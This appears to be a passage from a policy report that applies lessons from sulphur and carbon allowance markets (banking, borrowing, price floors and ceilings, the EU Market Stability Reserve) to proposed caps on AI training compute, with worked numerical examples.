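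Most real markets forbid or restrict borrowing, so the stock of saved allowances cannot fall below zero. Schennach (1998), in *The Economics of Pollution Permit Banking in the Context of Title IV*, showed that the price rises at the rate of interest while firms hold saved allowances. Once they have used these up, the price rises more slowly, and firms that would like to borrow from the future cannot. She also showed that saving ends at a finite date if the price without banking would eventually rise more slowly than the rate of interest. That condition held for sulphur dioxide but may not hold for training compute.

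Banking also lets firms shift their obligations between years when cuts turn out unexpectedly expensive or cheap, as Fell, MacKenzie and Pizer (2012) point out in *Prices versus Quantities versus Bankable Quantities*.

### What firms did with the right to save

The American sulphur dioxide market, the Acid Rain Program, began in 1995 with the 263 dirtiest generating units. In 2000 it expanded to more than 2,000 units and tightened its limits sharply. Power companies knew this change was coming, so they had good reason to save allowances.

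According to Ellerman and Montero in *The Temporal Efficiency of SO2 Emissions Trading*, companies in the SO2 trading program saved 11.65 million of the 38.1 million allowances issued for 1995–1999, or about 30%. Emissions fell by about twice as much as the cap required. In 2000 and 2001, the companies used 2.8 million of the saved allowances to ease compliance with the new limits. Early forecasts of the number saved had ranged from two to ten million.

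The economists Ellerman and Montero calculated the cheapest path of saving and found that the companies' actual path was reasonably close to it. Many observers, including the two economists at first, had thought that the companies saved too much. Ellerman and Montero concluded that critics had assumed too high an interest rate and had underestimated how well companies adapted to low allowance prices.

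The original wording of Europe's emissions trading directive, as given in Freie Universität Berlin's *Article 13*, let each country decide whether firms could exchange leftover 2007 allowances for 2008 ones. Alberola and Chevallier (2007) report in *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions* that every country except France and Poland refused, and that these two later refused too. The countries had Kyoto targets to meet from 2008. Any allowance carried over would have permitted emissions that counted against those targets, so households, transport and other sectors outside the scheme would have had to cut more.

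Without banking, a 2007 allowance would end up worth nothing if the market had a surplus, but in a shortage it would save its owner a €40 penalty and the cost of a 2008 allowance to cover the shortfall. Ellerman and Parsons used this to estimate the probability of a shortage from prices. With 2008 allowances at €20, a 2007 allowance was worth €60 in a shortage, so a price of €6 implied a 10% chance of one. Ifri's *Which lessons have we learned* describes the price falling from €30 to less than 20 cents. On the same figures, the lower price implies a chance of about one in 300.

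Alberola and Chevallier tested whether prices reacted to official communications between the European Commission and the French and Polish governments about the ban on carrying allowances over. The published version (2009) finds evidence that both countries' decisions contributed to the low price. Environmental Defense Fund's *Harvesting the Low Carbon Cornucopia* (2007) argues that the ban weakened firms' reasons to invest in early cuts. In a game simulation by Ehrhart and colleagues, cited by Alberola and Chevallier, players who could not carry allowances over invested too little at first and then faced a price spike.

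The ban protected the next phase from a surplus of 449 million allowances, which would have raised the supply for 2008–2012 by roughly 4% if all of it had been carried over.

Firms have been able to carry allowances from one phase to the next since 2008. *Directive 2003/87/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003), as later amended, makes allowances issued since 2013 valid indefinitely. The surplus at the end of the second phase was more than four times as large as at the end of the first, but the lowest price was just under €3 because firms could bank allowances they expected to need eventually. Banking also left the market with a surplus for years.

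### Why timing matters more for compute

Saving allowances suits carbon dioxide because warming depends mainly on the total accumulated in the atmosphere. If emitters can save allowances but not borrow them, they can only move emissions later, which is slightly better for the climate.

It matters both when compute is used and how much of it goes into a single training run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes a correlation between the compute used to train a model and the model's capabilities and risks, though it acknowledges that some researchers dispute this. If the correlation holds, saving allowances increases the risk because it lets developers use several years' allowances on one run.

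Laboratories also have an ordinary reason to save allowances, since training runs can be delayed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. If a run slips from December to February, a laboratory that can't bank allowances loses the ones it had set aside and has to buy more. To avoid that, it might start the run before its safety tests are ready.

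When a laboratory saves a year's allowances, nobody trains a model with them that year. This looks like a success if delay is itself the aim, as in the AI Futures Project's plan to postpone superintelligence until 2040, but the difficulty comes when the laboratory uses the saved allowances.

### What four years of saving buys

Suppose a laboratory receives allowances for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, trains nothing for three years, and uses everything in the fourth. Its run can be four times as large, at 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With *g* = 3, algorithms are by then 3³ = 27 times as efficient as in the first year, so the run is equivalent to

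27 × 2 × 10²⁷ = 5.4 × 10²⁸ first-year FLOP,

which is 108 times the laboratory's first allocation. With *g* = 2 the multiple is 32, and with *g* = 10 it is 4,000.

Most of this increase would have happened without saving. A laboratory that used its allowances every year would also have 27 times as much effective compute in its fourth year as in its first, so saving adds only a factor of four. At *g* = 3, better algorithms would provide that factor in another 15 months, so the saver reaches a given capability about 15 months earlier, after training nothing for three years. That might be a good trade for a public that wants delay, unless the lead determines who first builds something dangerous.

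The comparison is worse for total effective compute. The four allocations provide 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 times the first year's effective compute if they are used year by year, and 108 times if they are saved and used together.

To remove this gain, the regulator must divide a saved allowance by *g* each year. An allowance for *A* FLOP provides *g*ᵗ × *A* of effective compute if its owner uses it after *t* years, so reducing it to *A*/*g*ᵗ cancels the increase. At *g* = 3, an allowance for 10²⁴ FLOP would cover 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 3.7 × 10²² after three. The laboratory that saves in the example would then have 7.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the fourth year, equivalent in effective compute to 40 times the first allocation. Waiting would no longer increase the laboratory's total effective compute, though it could still use it all in one run.

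Bornstein and Bedi's inference allowances would need an even faster reduction. They are measured in power, so a saved allowance would gain from more efficient chips as well as better algorithms.

### How strongly laboratories would want to save

Technical progress discouraged saving in the sulphur market. Schennach found that power companies save fewer allowances if they expect cutting emissions to become cheaper, because they will need fewer later. The same would apply to a laboratory that only wanted to reach a fixed level of capability. But if laboratories compete to have the best model, better algorithms can make each FLOP more valuable.

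Suppose the value of a year's training rises with the square root of effective compute, *q* × *x*, where *x* is the number of FLOP used and *q* is the effective compute per FLOP. The value of one more FLOP is then proportional to √(*q*/*x*). If *x* is fixed and *q* triples every year, the allowance price rises by a factor of √3, or 73% a year. With an interest rate of 5%, every laboratory would save its allowances rather than sell them, until scarcity today had raised the current price so much that it was expected to rise by only 5% a year.

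In this example, the price rises at 5% a year only if use grows by a factor of 3/1.05², or about 2.7, each year. Suppose the regulator issues 100 units a year for four years and then the scheme ends. The industry would use about 13 units in the first year, 35 in the second, 95 in the third and 258 in the fourth. The rules would therefore allow use to rise steeply under a flat cap. Without an end date, Schennach's condition for saving to stop would not be met, and the stock of saved allowances would grow until demand or the rules changed.

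The calculation assumes that value rises with the square root of effective compute. If value rose only with the logarithm, the improvement in algorithms would cancel out, the price would stay flat, and nobody would save allowances for profit. A regulator could not know in advance which assumption was closer to the truth.

Shrinkage changes the condition for saving. The owner of a saved allowance has only 1/*g* of a new one a year later, so saving pays only if

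*P*ₜ₊₁ ≥ *g* × (1 + *r*) × *P*ₜ

With *g* = 3, the price of new allowances would have to rise by a factor of 3.15 a year for saving to break even. In the square-root example it rises by a factor of only 1.73, so a dollar of saved allowances would be worth 58 cents after a year. Laboratories would save only if a run was late. In that example, dividing saved allowances by about 1.65 a year would be enough to make speculation unprofitable, though saving would still increase total effective compute.

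### Ways to limit saving

The following table shows how several rules would affect the laboratory that receives 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year and waits until the fourth year, assuming that it buys no allowances from others and that *g* = 3.

| Rule | Largest run in year 4 | Effective compute of that run, as a multiple of the first allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited saving | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 108 |
| Allowances expire a year after the year of issue | 10²⁷ | 54 |
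| Saved allowances shrink threefold a year | 7.4 × 10²⁶ | 40 |
| No saving | 5 × 10²⁶ | 27 |
| Unlimited saving, ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP per run | 10²⁶ | 5.4 |

A ban on saving is the simplest rule, and it keeps the industry within the cap every year. But compute allowances would end each year worth either nothing or the penalty, as Europe's did in 2007, so the price would swing towards one or the other each December. Laboratories with spare allowances would hurry to use or sell them. On the earlier figures, the chips for 10²⁴ FLOP cost a little over $500,000, so once allowances were nearly free, any training worth more than that would be worth doing. To use up 100 allowances in December, a laboratory would need about 95,000 H100s for the month, and it might take them from customers or from safety work. The rush could not break the cap, but it would lead laboratories to do training that they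 had not thought worthwhile a month earlier.

Later expiry dates reduce the rush to use allowances before they expire and let a delayed training run go ahead. They also let more compute accumulate, and allowances of different ages would trade at different prices. If every allowance from a given year expired on the same day, the rush would come later. A regulator could stagger the dates by issuing allowances monthly, each valid for 18 months.

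Shrinkage avoids a deadline, but if it happens once a year, a laboratory loses two-thirds of its saved allowances on 31 December. Monthly reductions of about 9% have the same effect over a year, and a laboratory that postponed a run for three months would lose 24%. That is still a substantial loss, and some laboratories will wait because their safety tests found a problem. The law must also assume a value of *g* to set the rate of shrinkage. If it assumes 3 and the true value is 10, the effective compute of a saved allowance still grows 3.3-fold each year, whereas it falls by a third if the true value is 2.

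Holding limits restrict how many allowances one company may own. If the laboratory in the example could carry over at most one year's allocation, its training run would be the same size as under the one-year expiry rule. Such limits make it harder to corner the market, but twenty laboratories could each save the maximum and use all their allowances in the same year. The regulator would also have to trace allowances held through subsidiaries, brokers and contracts for later delivery. A limit low enough to prevent a dangerous run might also prevent a large developer from assembling enough allowances for an ordinary one.

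None of these four rules stops one laboratory from buying the whole industry's allowances. Under the earlier cap of 10²⁸ FLOP a year, unlimited saving would let that laboratory put four years' worth, or 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, into a single run. The regulator should therefore set a per-run ceiling as well as the cap, whatever it decides about banking. With a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, the laboratory in the example could use its own four years' allowances for twenty runs of that size. That would still be a burst of activity, but a less dangerous one if the danger lies in the largest model.

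A ceiling also prevents large runs that would have been valuable and safe. Developers could evade it by splitting a job into pieces, as Christoph warns, or by resuming training on a finished model and calling it a new run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists two ways to enforce limits through hardware. One is to restrict the connections between chips, since a very large run needs thousands of them to exchange data quickly. The other is to require several parties' consent before a risky run can start.

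Better algorithms weaken a fixed ceiling just as they weaken the cap. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) says its reporting threshold may have to fall as algorithms become more efficient. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that is meant to rise so that it covers only a few frontier systems. Both approaches make sense for their purposes, because a threshold meant to cover only the leading systems has to rise as those systems use more compute, while a ceiling meant to keep a particular capability out of reach has to fall as algorithms improve.

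For compute, it would be reasonable to combine a per-run ceiling with allowances that stay valid for a few months into the next year. Developers could then finish late runs, and few unused allowances would accumulate.

### Borrowing from future years

The EU allowed some borrowing almost by accident, because firms received each year's free allowances before they had to surrender allowances for the previous year's emissions. A firm that was short for 2005 could therefore use allowances meant for 2006. Alberola and Chevallier note that this worked within a trading phase but not between phases. Allowances issued since 2021 are labelled with their ten-year period and are not valid before it starts, so firms cannot use 2031 allowances to cover 2030 emissions. The American sulphur programme did not allow borrowing. *A General Equilibrium Approach to Carbon Permit Banking* (Dubois, Sahuc and Vermandel,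 2025), which models a carbon market to 2050, also rules out borrowing.

Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, found that firms free to save and borrow allowances one for one often cause too much damage in the early years, because they prefer to postpone the cost of cutting pollution. The usual remedy is to charge interest on borrowing, so that a firm that borrows 100 allowances repays, say, 110.

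Borrowing also gives a firm a reason to lobby for a looser cap, because the allowances it must repay would become cheaper. Suppose a laboratory uses its own 500 allowances of 10²⁴ FLOP this year and borrows 1,500 from the next three years. At $1.5 million per allowance, it owes $2.25 billion. If it persuades legislators to loosen the cap enough to halve the price, it saves over $1.1 billion. A laboratory that had saved 1,500 allowances would lose the same amount, so it would lobby against the change. Alberola and Chevallier cite Grubb and Neuhoff's concern that large debts could constrain negotiations over the next cap. The problem would be worse in an industry with a few large developers, since they might all borrow to keep up with one another and then ask for relief together.

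Algorithmic progress makes it hard even to set the interest rate on borrowed allowances. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (*g* = 3), a laboratory that borrows three allowances now should repay only one next year to keep effective compute equal, because that one would produce as much capability then as the three do now. A regulator that applied this formula would encourage laboratories to borrow and train sooner. If the purpose of the cap is delay, borrowers should instead repay more allowances than they borrowed.

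A laboratory that borrows allowances to train a dangerous model this year doesn't make the model safer by training nothing next year, and it may go bankrupt before it repays them. A regulator could still let laboratories cover an overrun of a few per cent with next year's allowances, perhaps giving up two for each one borrowed, so that they don't have to abandon a nearly finished run.

### Whether a cap stores up a later jump

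Saved allowances are one part of a broader problem called a compute overhang. While a cap limits training, chips keep getting cheaper and researchers may keep finding better methods. If the cap ends suddenly, developers can use everything that has built up all at once.

The stricter the cap, the more compute can jump when it ends. Suppose a flat FLOP cap lasts five years, chips improve by 49% a year per dollar, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year (*g* = 3). Developers use the better algorithms as they arrive, so effective compute grows 243-fold under the cap, and this gain does not build up. When the cap ends, a laboratory with an unchanged budget can afford about 7.3 times as many operations. If the regulator had instead divided the cap by three every year to keep effective compute constant, the gain from algorithms would also have been held back, and the laboratory's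 compute would jump nearly 1,800-fold.

The jump would take developers no further than they would have got without a cap. At the recent pace, with training compute growing fivefold a year and *g* = 3, effective compute would have grown about 760,000-fold over the same five years. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether it is worse to reach a dangerous level suddenly and late than gradually and early. A sudden jump skips the intermediate models, whose failures might have served as warnings. But five years is a long time for safety research, and a cap could be phased out gradually.

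*Additional research for Plan A* reports Tom Davidson's criticism that the plan adds "dry tinder", meaning large amounts of compute that the rules keep away from research on more capable models. If the rules broke down, companies could quickly redirect that compute to such research. A cap on training alone has the same weakness, since companies would go on buying chips to serve customers. The post suggests a version of Plan A that mainly limits compute instead of algorithms, which would leave less compute to redirect and be easier to enforce.

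A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that limits on giant computing clusters would buy time but might not prevent extinction if AI researchers could still communicate, because one of them might find a method that needed far less compute and the limit would then no longer protect anyone. In the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, another participant replied that sudden leaps in model design that work far below frontier scale have been rare, and saw no reason for them to become more common under the plan.

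The evidence on algorithms gives some support to sceptics of overhang. If most algorithmic gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, better methods would build up more slowly under a cap, though they would produce gains again as soon as it ended. Chips are the more certain part of the overhang, and a cap on training does little to stop companies from accumulating them.

A regulator could spread the release over time by raising the cap in steps, but this would be slow. The cap might let training compute grow fivefold a year, as in the recent past, while chips kept improving and budgets stayed the same. After a flat cap, it would then catch up with what laboratories could afford in under two years. After the stricter cap, which fell by two-thirds each year, catching up would take about six years, longer than the stricter cap had been in force.

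## Price floors and price ceilings

Under a fixed cap, the price of an allowance can fall to almost nothing or rise to whatever the most eager developer will pay, even if laboratories can save allowances. Several governments keep the price of carbon allowances within a range, which economists call a price collar, by changing how many they sell.

### How a collar works at an auction

In the earlier auction of 100 allowances, one laboratory bid for 60 at $3 million each, a second for 50 at $2 million and a third for 40 at $1.5 million. The price was $2 million per allowance.

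A price floor, or reserve price, is the lowest bid the regulator accepts. If the floor is $2.5 million, only the first laboratory can buy allowances. It pays $2.5 million for each of its 60 allowances, and the regulator keeps the other 40.

To impose a ceiling, the regulator sells extra allowances whenever the price would otherwise exceed a trigger price. Suppose the trigger is $1.6 million. Bidders will pay at least that much for 110 allowances, so the regulator sells ten extra and everyone pays $1.6 million. If it has only five extra to sell, the second laboratory still gets fewer than it bid for and the price stays at $2 million.

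A ceiling is hard if the regulator will sell as many allowances as firms want at the trigger price, and soft if it has only a limited reserve to sell. The Congressional Budget Office's *Managing Allowance Prices in a Cap-and-Trade Program* describes a hard floor, under which the government must buy back an unlimited number of allowances at a fixed price. A reserve price is another kind of floor, but it only holds back new sales, so it does little if firms already have plenty of allowances or get most of them free.

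The price collar came out of the debate over whether to tax pollution or cap it. Marc Roberts and Michael Spence showed in 1976 that a regulator who doesn't know what cuts will cost can expect a better result from permits with a collar than from a tax or a cap alone. Pizer (2002), in *Combining price and quantity controls to mitigate global climate change*, simulated climate policy with uncertain costs and found that controlling the price was more efficient than fixing the quantity. A cap with extra permits on sale at a trigger price also did much better than a plain cap. According to Jacoby and Ellerman (2002), in *The "Safety Valve" and Climate Policy*, supporters of this "safety valve" also hoped it would reduce opposition to the Kyoto Protocol from people who feared high costs.

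If firms can save allowances and expect much higher prices later, they can buy huge numbers at a hard ceiling and keep them. Murray, Newell and Pizer (2008), in *Balancing Cost and Emissions Certainty*, therefore proposed limiting the extra supply to a fixed reserve. Fell, Burtraw and colleagues (2012), in *Soft and hard price collars in a cap-and-trade system*, compared the two designs in a model with uncertain emissions and costs. A larger reserve always lowered the expected cost of compliance, but each addition lowered it by less than the one before. An article from the same research programme, Resources for the Future's *Collaring Price Volatility in a Carbon Offset Market*, estimates that a scheme without a collar might cost about 15% more a year for the same expected emissions cuts.

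### California at the floor

California and Québec hold joint auctions every quarter, with a price floor that rises each year by 5% plus inflation. In February 2026 the floor was $27.94, and bidders paid that price for 55.0 million current allowances, according to the California Air Resources Board's *California and Quebec release summary results from 46th joint cap-and-invest allowance auction*. About 219,000 of the 6.5 million allowances offered for use from 2029 went unsold. The price rose to $28.81 in May, when California and Québec sold 49.6 million allowances, and to $32.48 in August, when the Board reported sales of 49.0 million.

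Environmental Defense Fund's *California's latest cap-and-invest auction reflects growing market confidence and progress towards linkage* (2026) suggests that new market rules, which the state completed in May, may have helped the recovery. It also estimates that more than a year of auctions at or near the floor cost the state billions of dollars in revenue. The floor probably prevented a larger loss, but E&E News' *Dismal California carbon auction sparks call for higher permit prices* reports that a local chapter of the Climate Reality Project asked regulators to raise it.

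California may also sell allowances each quarter from its Allowance Price Containment Reserve, and state law has required a hard price ceiling since 2021. Prices in 2026 have been too low for either measure to take effect.

### The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative above its ceiling

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), which caps carbon dioxide from power stations in eleven northeastern and mid-Atlantic states, has a soft price ceiling. Once the auction price passes a trigger, a reserve of extra allowances, equal to about a tenth of the year's cap, goes on sale on top of the cap.

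| Auction | Trigger price | Reserve allowances sold | Auction price |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | $14.88 | 5.6 million | $14.88 |
| March 2024 | $15.92 | 8.4 million | $16.00 |
| September 2024 | $15.92 | none left | $25.75 |
| March 2025 | $17.03 | 8.1 million | $19.76 |
| September 2025 | $17.03 | none left | $22.25 |
| March 2026 | $18.22 | 7.9 million | $24.99 |
| June 2026 | $18.22 | none left | $35.00 |
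| September 2026 | $18.22 | 1.1 million | $37.65 |

The price ceiling of the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) held in December 2023, when the reserve had enough allowances for everyone willing to pay the trigger price (RGGI, 2023). RGGI sold the whole 2024 reserve in March and had none left by September (RGGI, 2024). It used up the reserve again in March 2025, so it had none to release when the price passed the trigger that September (RGGI, 2025). In March 2026 the reserve added 43% to the number of allowances in the auction, but the price was still well above the trigger, according to RGGI's *Auction 71 Market Monitor Report* (2026). The small reserve for September 2026 came from Virginia, which rejoined in July. That auction was the first to raise more than $1 billion (Courtin, Goodman and Brindle, *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion*,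 2026).

Once the reserve had run out, traders began trading on their expectations of what the states would do. Xpansiv, which runs environmental markets, reports in its *RGGI Market Update* (2026) that prices fell to $37 after RGGI said on 8 May that it was monitoring the market. They then rose to about $45 as traders decided that the states had few ways to bring down 2026 prices. After the June auction, RGGI (2026) announced that the states would consider further measures to keep electricity affordable.

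RGGI also has a price floor of $2.69 and a higher threshold of $8.41, below which most of the states withhold some allowances. Both are now so far below the allowance price that they have no effect.

The ten states that were members before Virginia returned plan to lower their cap to 69.8 million allowances in 2027. *States are moving forward to strengthen the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative* (Courtin, 2026) reports that New York was the first to finalise the new rules, which will lower the cap by about 8.5 million a year until 2033. Xpansiv's *RGGI Market Update* (2025) says there will also be two reserves of 11.7 million each. If power companies buy both, 93.2 million allowances will be available in 2027, compared with roughly 86 million for the same states in 2026, so the larger reserves could cancel the first year's tightening.

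### British and European rules for price spikes

Britain's emissions trading scheme has a firm price floor and a discretionary price ceiling. According to ICAP, the government raised the floor from £22 to £28 on 8 April 2026 and will adjust it for inflation every year from 2027. The UK government's *Taking part in the UK Emissions Trading Scheme markets* explains that unsold allowances are spread across the next four auctions, up to 125% of each auction's original size, and that any excess goes into a separate account.

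In the UK Emissions Trading Scheme, the authorities may intervene against high prices if the allowance price stays above three times its average over the preceding two years for six months in a row. The UK ETS Authority's *UK Emissions Trading Scheme main authority response* keeps this rule and leaves intervention to the authorities' discretion. Lower thresholds applied during the scheme's first two years. Prices passed them in December 2021 and January 2022, but the authorities released no extra allowances either time. A planned link with the EU market could replace these rules.

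The EU's main carbon market has no price floor. To limit price spikes, it releases 75 million allowances, equal to about 6% of the 2026 cap, if the average price over six months exceeds 2.4 times the average over the previous two years. Prices have never met this condition. If the previous two years had averaged €73.43, the 2025 price, the six-month average would have to exceed €176.

The British and European clauses compare the price with its recent levels, so a steady rise can fail to trigger them. If the price doubled every year, its average over six months would be only about 2.2 times that of the preceding two years, and neither clause would apply. This weakness would matter in a compute market, where demand might grow quickly for years.

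The EU chose a stronger mechanism for its second carbon market, ETS2, which will cover fuel for buildings, road transport and small industry. The full launch is now due in 2028, after a one-year delay that Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council reach provisional agreement on market stability reserve* attributes to the deal on the EU's 2040 climate target. A reserve will release extra allowances when the price passes €45 a tonne in 2020 prices, or roughly €55 to €60 today. In June 2026 negotiators provisionally agreed to raise each release from 20 million allowances to 40 million and to allow two releases a year, according to Brussels Signal's *Council and Parliament strike deal on ETS2 market stability reserve* (2026). Brussels Signal calls the new yearly maximum of 80 million a fourfold increase, but IRU, a road-transport organisation, says the old maximum was 40 million, which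 would make the increase twofold. The full reserve of 600 million allowances will remain available after 2030.

This is still a soft ceiling, and prices may exceed it from the start. S&P Global's *Brussels adopts measures to curb price volatility in EU ETS2* (2025) reports that ETS2 allowance futures were priced at €70.98 in November 2025, well above the trigger and more than two years before the full launch.

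### Why prices tend to reach one end of the collar

California's allowance price stayed near its floor for more than a year, and RGGI's rose above its ceiling. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues (2019) explain why a price might rarely settle between a floor and a ceiling. Using only information available before California's market opened, they estimated how much firms would emit without a carbon price and how much other policies would cut emissions. Both estimates were very uncertain, and the uncertainty was much larger than the cuts any politically acceptable carbon price could produce. They therefore concluded that the floor or the ceiling would very likely set the price.

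Suppose emissions before any response to the price are equally likely to fall anywhere from 10% below the forecast to 10% above it. If moving the price from floor to ceiling changes emissions by only 3 percentage points, the market can balance at a price between the two in only 3 of those 20 points. The chance of such a price is therefore at most 15%.

Demand for training compute is much less certain, though it may respond more to the price. If its price elasticity is a constant 0.5, demand is proportional to one over the square root of the price, so a fourfold price increase halves demand. With a floor at half the starting price and a ceiling at twice the starting price, demand at the ceiling would therefore be half of demand at the floor.

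If demand could do anything from staying flat to growing fivefold in a year, with equal chances on a logarithmic scale, the regulator might set the cap for the middle of that range. The price would then have a 43% chance of staying inside the collar in the first year. If demand kept growing at the same unknown rate and the regulator had fixed the caps in advance, that chance would fall to 14% in the third year. The remaining 86% would be split equally between the floor and the ceiling.

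### A hard ceiling when demand triples

Suppose the cap stays at 10,000 allowances and demand triples in a year. With *D* as demand relative to the starting year and *P* as the price relative to the starting price, compute use as a multiple of the cap is

*Q* = *D*/√*P*

*D*, *Q* and *P* all start at 1. Once *D* is 3, keeping *Q* at 1 requires √*P* = 3, so the price rises ninefold, from $1.5 million to $13.5 million per allowance. With a hard ceiling of $3 million, twice the starting price, laboratories instead use 3/√2, or about 2.1, times the cap, and the regulator has to sell about 11,200 extra allowances at the ceiling price.

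| Years in which demand triples | Price needed to hold the cap, relative to the start | Compute used with a hard ceiling at twice the starting price, relative to the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 81 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 729 | 19 |

From the second year on, compute triples every year, just as it would without a cap. The price ceiling only keeps it 29% below what laboratories would use at the starting price. In effect, the scheme has become a fixed tax on training. Better algorithms add to this growth, so with *g* = 3, effective compute is already 6.4 times the starting level after one year.

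Nobody knows the true elasticity, because nobody has sold such allowances. If it were 1, the price would have to triple to hold the cap, and allowances issued under the hard ceiling would total 1.5 times the cap. If it were 0.25, the price would have to rise 81-fold, and the total would be 2.5 times the cap.

Banking allowances would make matters worse, because a laboratory that expected legislators to raise the price ceiling next year could buy enough allowances for several years' training at today's price.

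### Whether a compute market should have a ceiling

Supporters of a ceiling can argue that no legislature would tolerate a ninefold price increase. If legislators repealed the scheme, laboratories would use at least three times the old cap, so a ceiling that let them use 2.1 times the cap might be less harmful. RGGI's states began looking for new ways to contain costs when their price reached $35, and the EU strengthened the ETS2 mechanism before the market had fully opened.

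Demand for allowances could triple if someone discovered a method that made very large training runs much more valuable. Under a hard price ceiling, the regulator would then have to sell the most extra allowances just when large runs were most valuable and perhaps most dangerous, before anyone knew what the new models could do.

The political argument for a price ceiling is also weaker for compute than for carbon. Carbon prices reach millions of households through electricity and fuel bills, while a few companies would pay directly for training allowances. At $13.5 million each, 10,000 allowances would cost $135 billion, about a fifth of what the largest technology companies are spending on computing clusters this year. The government would collect that money if it auctioned the allowances. Large companies could pay, though they could also lobby hard for relief, and start-ups would struggle.

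A floor without a ceiling would limit the damage from an overgenerous cap. In the earlier example of an overestimated growth rate, laboratories need at most 39 of the 84 units issued over three years. If they have to buy every allowance at a meaningful floor price and cannot save any, the regulator keeps the other 45. It should cancel them instead of offering them again as Britain does, because with *g* = 3 an allowance sold a year late permits three times as much effective compute.

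Such a floor would need limits on banking. The Congressional Budget Office found that where firms can bank allowances, a floor would raise prices in the near term but probably not reduce total emissions. The floor would also need to rise quickly. In the earlier example where the value of training rises with the square root of effective compute, the price of an allowance increases by 73% a year. A floor that rose by 8% a year, as California's did in 2026, would soon be too low to affect the price.

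A small soft reserve would limit price rises when demand is modestly higher than expected. Suppose the regulator can sell 1,000 allowances on top of the 10,000 once the price doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price does not more than double until demand is 56% above its starting level, compared with 41% without the reserve. If demand triples, the price still rises to 7.4 times its starting level, but laboratories use at most 10% more than the cap. Acadia Center's *RGGI auction sets new highs, demonstrates need for climate and justice reforms* objected that even a limited release undermined RGGI's environmental integrity, and the same objection would apply to compute.

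To meet it, the regulator could take the 1,000 allowances from next year's cap. Total compute over the two years would stay the same, but, as with borrowing, laboratories would train sooner and then press the regulator to forgive the debt. If demand tripled again, next year's 9,000 allowances would each cost 100 times the starting price instead of 81 times.

Holding back 1,000 of this year's 10,000 allowances would be safer, because laboratories could never use more than the cap, however high the price went. California originally filled its reserve this way, with allowances from within its caps. In a year of ordinary demand, however, laboratories would have only 9,000 allowances and pay about 23% more for each.

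## Reserves that add or withdraw allowances automatically

A price collar reacts to the price of allowances, whereas the EU's Market Stability Reserve (MSR) reacts to how many allowances firms have saved. If firms hold more than a fixed number, the EU auctions fewer allowances and puts the rest in the reserve. If they hold too few, it auctions extra allowances from the reserve. The law contains the whole formula, so nobody has to decide each year whether to intervene.

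Lawmakers agreed to create the reserve in 2015 to deal with the surplus from the second trading phase, and it began operating in 2019.

### The yearly count

The formula starts from the number of allowances in circulation, which is roughly everything firms have received since 2008 minus everything they have used. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) gives these figures for 31 December 2025:

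| | Millions |
|---|---|
| Allowances saved from 2008–2012 | 1,749.5 |
| Free allowances, 2013–2025 | 9,229.7 |
| Auctioned allowances, 2013–2025 | 8,779.4 |
| International credits that firms used for 2013–2020 | 497.2 |
| Allowances sold to fund clean technology | 300.0 |
| Allowances that governments used to meet other climate targets | 37.0 |
| Minus emissions, 2013–2025 | −19,568.6 |
| Minus voluntary cancellations | −0.7 |
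| **In circulation** | **1,023.5** |

The count excludes allowances held in the reserve. By law it includes 37 million that governments gave up, although no firm can use them. It does not subtract the allowances that airlines needed before 2024 beyond those issued to them. The Commission has proposed subtracting these, which would lower the count by about 173 million, almost as much as the reserve will withdraw this year.

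The count determines what happens over twelve months, starting in the following September:

| Allowances in circulation | Change in auctions |
|---|---|
| More than 1,096 million | Reduced by 24% of the count |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Reduced by the excess over 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
| Less than 400 million | Increased by 100 million |

The wide middle range exists because firms need some banked allowances. Power companies, for instance, sell electricity years ahead and buy allowances to cover those sales. The two upper rules give the same result at 1,096 million, because 24% of that figure and its excess over 833 million are both 263 million.

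If a year ends with 1,200 million allowances in circulation, the Commission publishes that figure by the start of the following June. The reserve then takes in 24% of it, or 288 million allowances, over the 12 months from September. Governments auction 24 million fewer allowances each month and place them in the reserve instead, which has taken in 96 million by New Year and all 288 million by the end of August.

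The count for 2024 was 1,148 million allowances, so the reserve took in 24% of it, or about 276 million. The count fell by nearly 11% in 2025, according to Budín's *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn* (2026). Carbon Pulse's *EU's Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026) reports that the count had dropped below a key threshold for the first time. The reserve will therefore take in only the excess over 833 million, about 190 million, between September 2026 and August 2027.

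### Cancellation and the 2026 review

Since 2023, the EU has cancelled any allowances above 400 million in its carbon market reserve. It has cancelled more than 3 billion this way, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). That is more than two and a half times the cap for 2026.

In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances and keep them for future shortages. Energy Connects' *EU Offers Carbon Market Concessions to Tame Energy Prices* calls this milder than some traders had expected, because the thresholds and the intake rate would stay the same. Carbon Pulse's *Axing MSR 'invalidation clause' risks new oversupply shock in EU carbon market* (2026) reports an objection from the campaign group Carbon Market Watch that the change would "neutralise" the reserve's main function. Negotiators compromised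 on 20 October by keeping cancellation but raising the threshold for it to 700 million allowances. The European Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*.

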